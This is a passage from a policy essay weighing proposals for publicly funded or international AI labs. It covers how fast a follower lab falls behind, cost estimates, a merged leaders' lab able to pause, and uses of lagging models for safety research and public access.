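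Whether the gap grows depends on the lab's speed. If it starts $L_0$ years behind and works at a fraction $r$ of the leaders' pace, then after $t$ years its lag is

$$L = L_0 + (1 - r)\,t.$$

A lab moving at 80% of the leaders' pace falls another 2.4 months behind every year. At half their pace it loses six months a year, so a lab that began one year behind would be three years behind after four years. ITER has taken about twice as long as its members planned, so an AI lab that repeated its record while competitors kept to schedule would move at about half their pace. Just to keep its lag constant, a lab has to move as fast as the leaders ($r = 1$).

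Followers have an easier task, though, because they can copy. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In the 2025 supercomputer dataset, China had about a fifth of America's computing power. A follower with fewer resources can therefore stay fairly close, at least in one field. But Z.ai is one company in one country, so its success doesn't show that a group of governments could do the same.

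Copying may also become harder. Leicht argues that followers learn a lot by using the leaders' models, and that they will lose this chance to learn if the best models stay inside the companies or the American government. The leaders also use their own AI agents to speed up research. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the work that coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. If companies keep much better agents for themselves than they sell, $r$ will fall for everyone else.

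Leicht proposes spending far more, and estimates that a lab with a real chance of success would cost about $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for chips and data centres. That is about ten times as much per year as the Centre for Future Generations proposed for Europe. The lab might release a frontier model two years after its launch. Leicht admits that the estimate is rough and doubts that governments would ever agree to spend that much. About $80 billion of the total would go on subsidies and payments to keep the support of voters and host regions, an expense that no company faces in the same form.

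Abecassis and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, are more hopeful. They argue that mid-sized economies could reach the frontier by pooling computers, data and researchers, and by choosing research that doesn't depend on matching American spending. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, whose models came close to the best at lower cost. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China.

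The 87 is less impressive than it sounds because it counts people by where they come from. It includes French researchers at American companies, for example, whom the lab would still have to persuade to leave. According to the same memo, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 7% of America's computing capacity in October 2025. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members would need to invest much more to keep up as the frontier moved.

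The critics have the better case against any catch-up lab that governments have actually offered to fund. But lack of money would hold such a lab back at least as much as shared control would. A lab run by a single European country on EFAI's budget would fall behind too.

### Labs without a faster competitor

Brundage's joint lab would avoid the race by including the leaders. If it was far ahead of everyone else, it could slow down when safety required it. A small outside project couldn't win even by ignoring safety altogether. Brundage accepts that the merged lab might turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and wants its founders to plan in advance how to close it.

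Such a lab could waste a good deal and still lead. If five companies with equal computing power merged and the new organisation used it half as well, it would still have the equivalent of

$$5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$$

companies' computing power. That is about a year's growth at the current rate. The margin over China would be larger if all of America's capacity stood behind the project. With five times China's computing power, it could stop expanding altogether, and at 2.5 times a year China would need

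$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 2.5} \approx 1.8 \text{ years}$$

to draw level. The project could survive a few slow decisions, but not disputes like the ones at ITER that went on for six years.

The hard part is persuading the leaders to join. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always hoped the field would collaborate scientifically as it approached AGI (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). His answer depended on everyone else agreeing first. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the U.S. and Chinese governments back a single lab, which would remove the most likely fast competitor. But the two governments would have to trust each other with a technology that both consider vital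 to their security.

Slowness is part of what supporters of an exclusive lab want. Forethought thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable if AI began to improve itself quickly. If a treaty banned competitors, whether the lab stayed ahead would depend more on inspectors than on its managers. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge proposes pairing a central lab with a monitoring agency. Under the plan in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, only countries that made verifiable commitments about safe computing could import large numbers of chips.

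If a monopoly were slow, its members would wait longer for medicines and other benefits, and impatient ones might leave. Anyone cheating in secret would also have more time to catch up. Forethought lists bureaucracy and bad decisions among its main worries, and the Forethought author has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it down.

### When being behind does little harm

A safety lab can do much of its work on older models. Brundage notes that outside researchers studying the inner workings of AI already use open models slightly behind the best. If the lag is six or seven months, methods they develop on one model will often still apply to the next. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest systems, so the lab would also need the access to them that Chatham House calls for. The companies could provide it through a special interface or by inviting researchers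 in. A year of argument over access would delay the lab's work more than having no frontier model of its own.

Shared access to AI is another purpose that doesn't always need the best model. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes a non-profit service that lets people anywhere use Apertus, the Swiss public model, over the web. A year-old model may be good enough to help pupils with homework or translate official forms, but it would be much less useful against an attacker who had the newest one.

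Leicht rejects this middle ground, arguing that other countries should simply buy American companies' best models if they stay on sale, and that a second-rate substitute won't protect anyone if they don't. This overlooks cases where access fails briefly or only for particular uses. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a foreign provider can restrict or end its service at any time, and that the licence for Meta's open Llama models forbids most military uses. A hospital that lost its usual model for a month would be better off with an older one than with none. Leicht also concedes that followers slightly weaken the American companies' leverage and are useful for work with confidential data.

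Governments might also want a lab as a bargaining chip. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the United States refused to share control of its project. European governments founded Airbus to compete with Boeing, and it now has most of the market for large airliners. But Airbus had time to catch up because an airliner design sells for decades. A new AI model can be out of date within a year.

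The threat could work before the lab had trained anything, if the Americans believed the lab might succeed and the allies asked for little. It would weaken once the lab opened and visibly fell behind. Allies that wanted a share in an American project would then get more bargaining power from the Dutch machines that print advanced chips than from their own lab.
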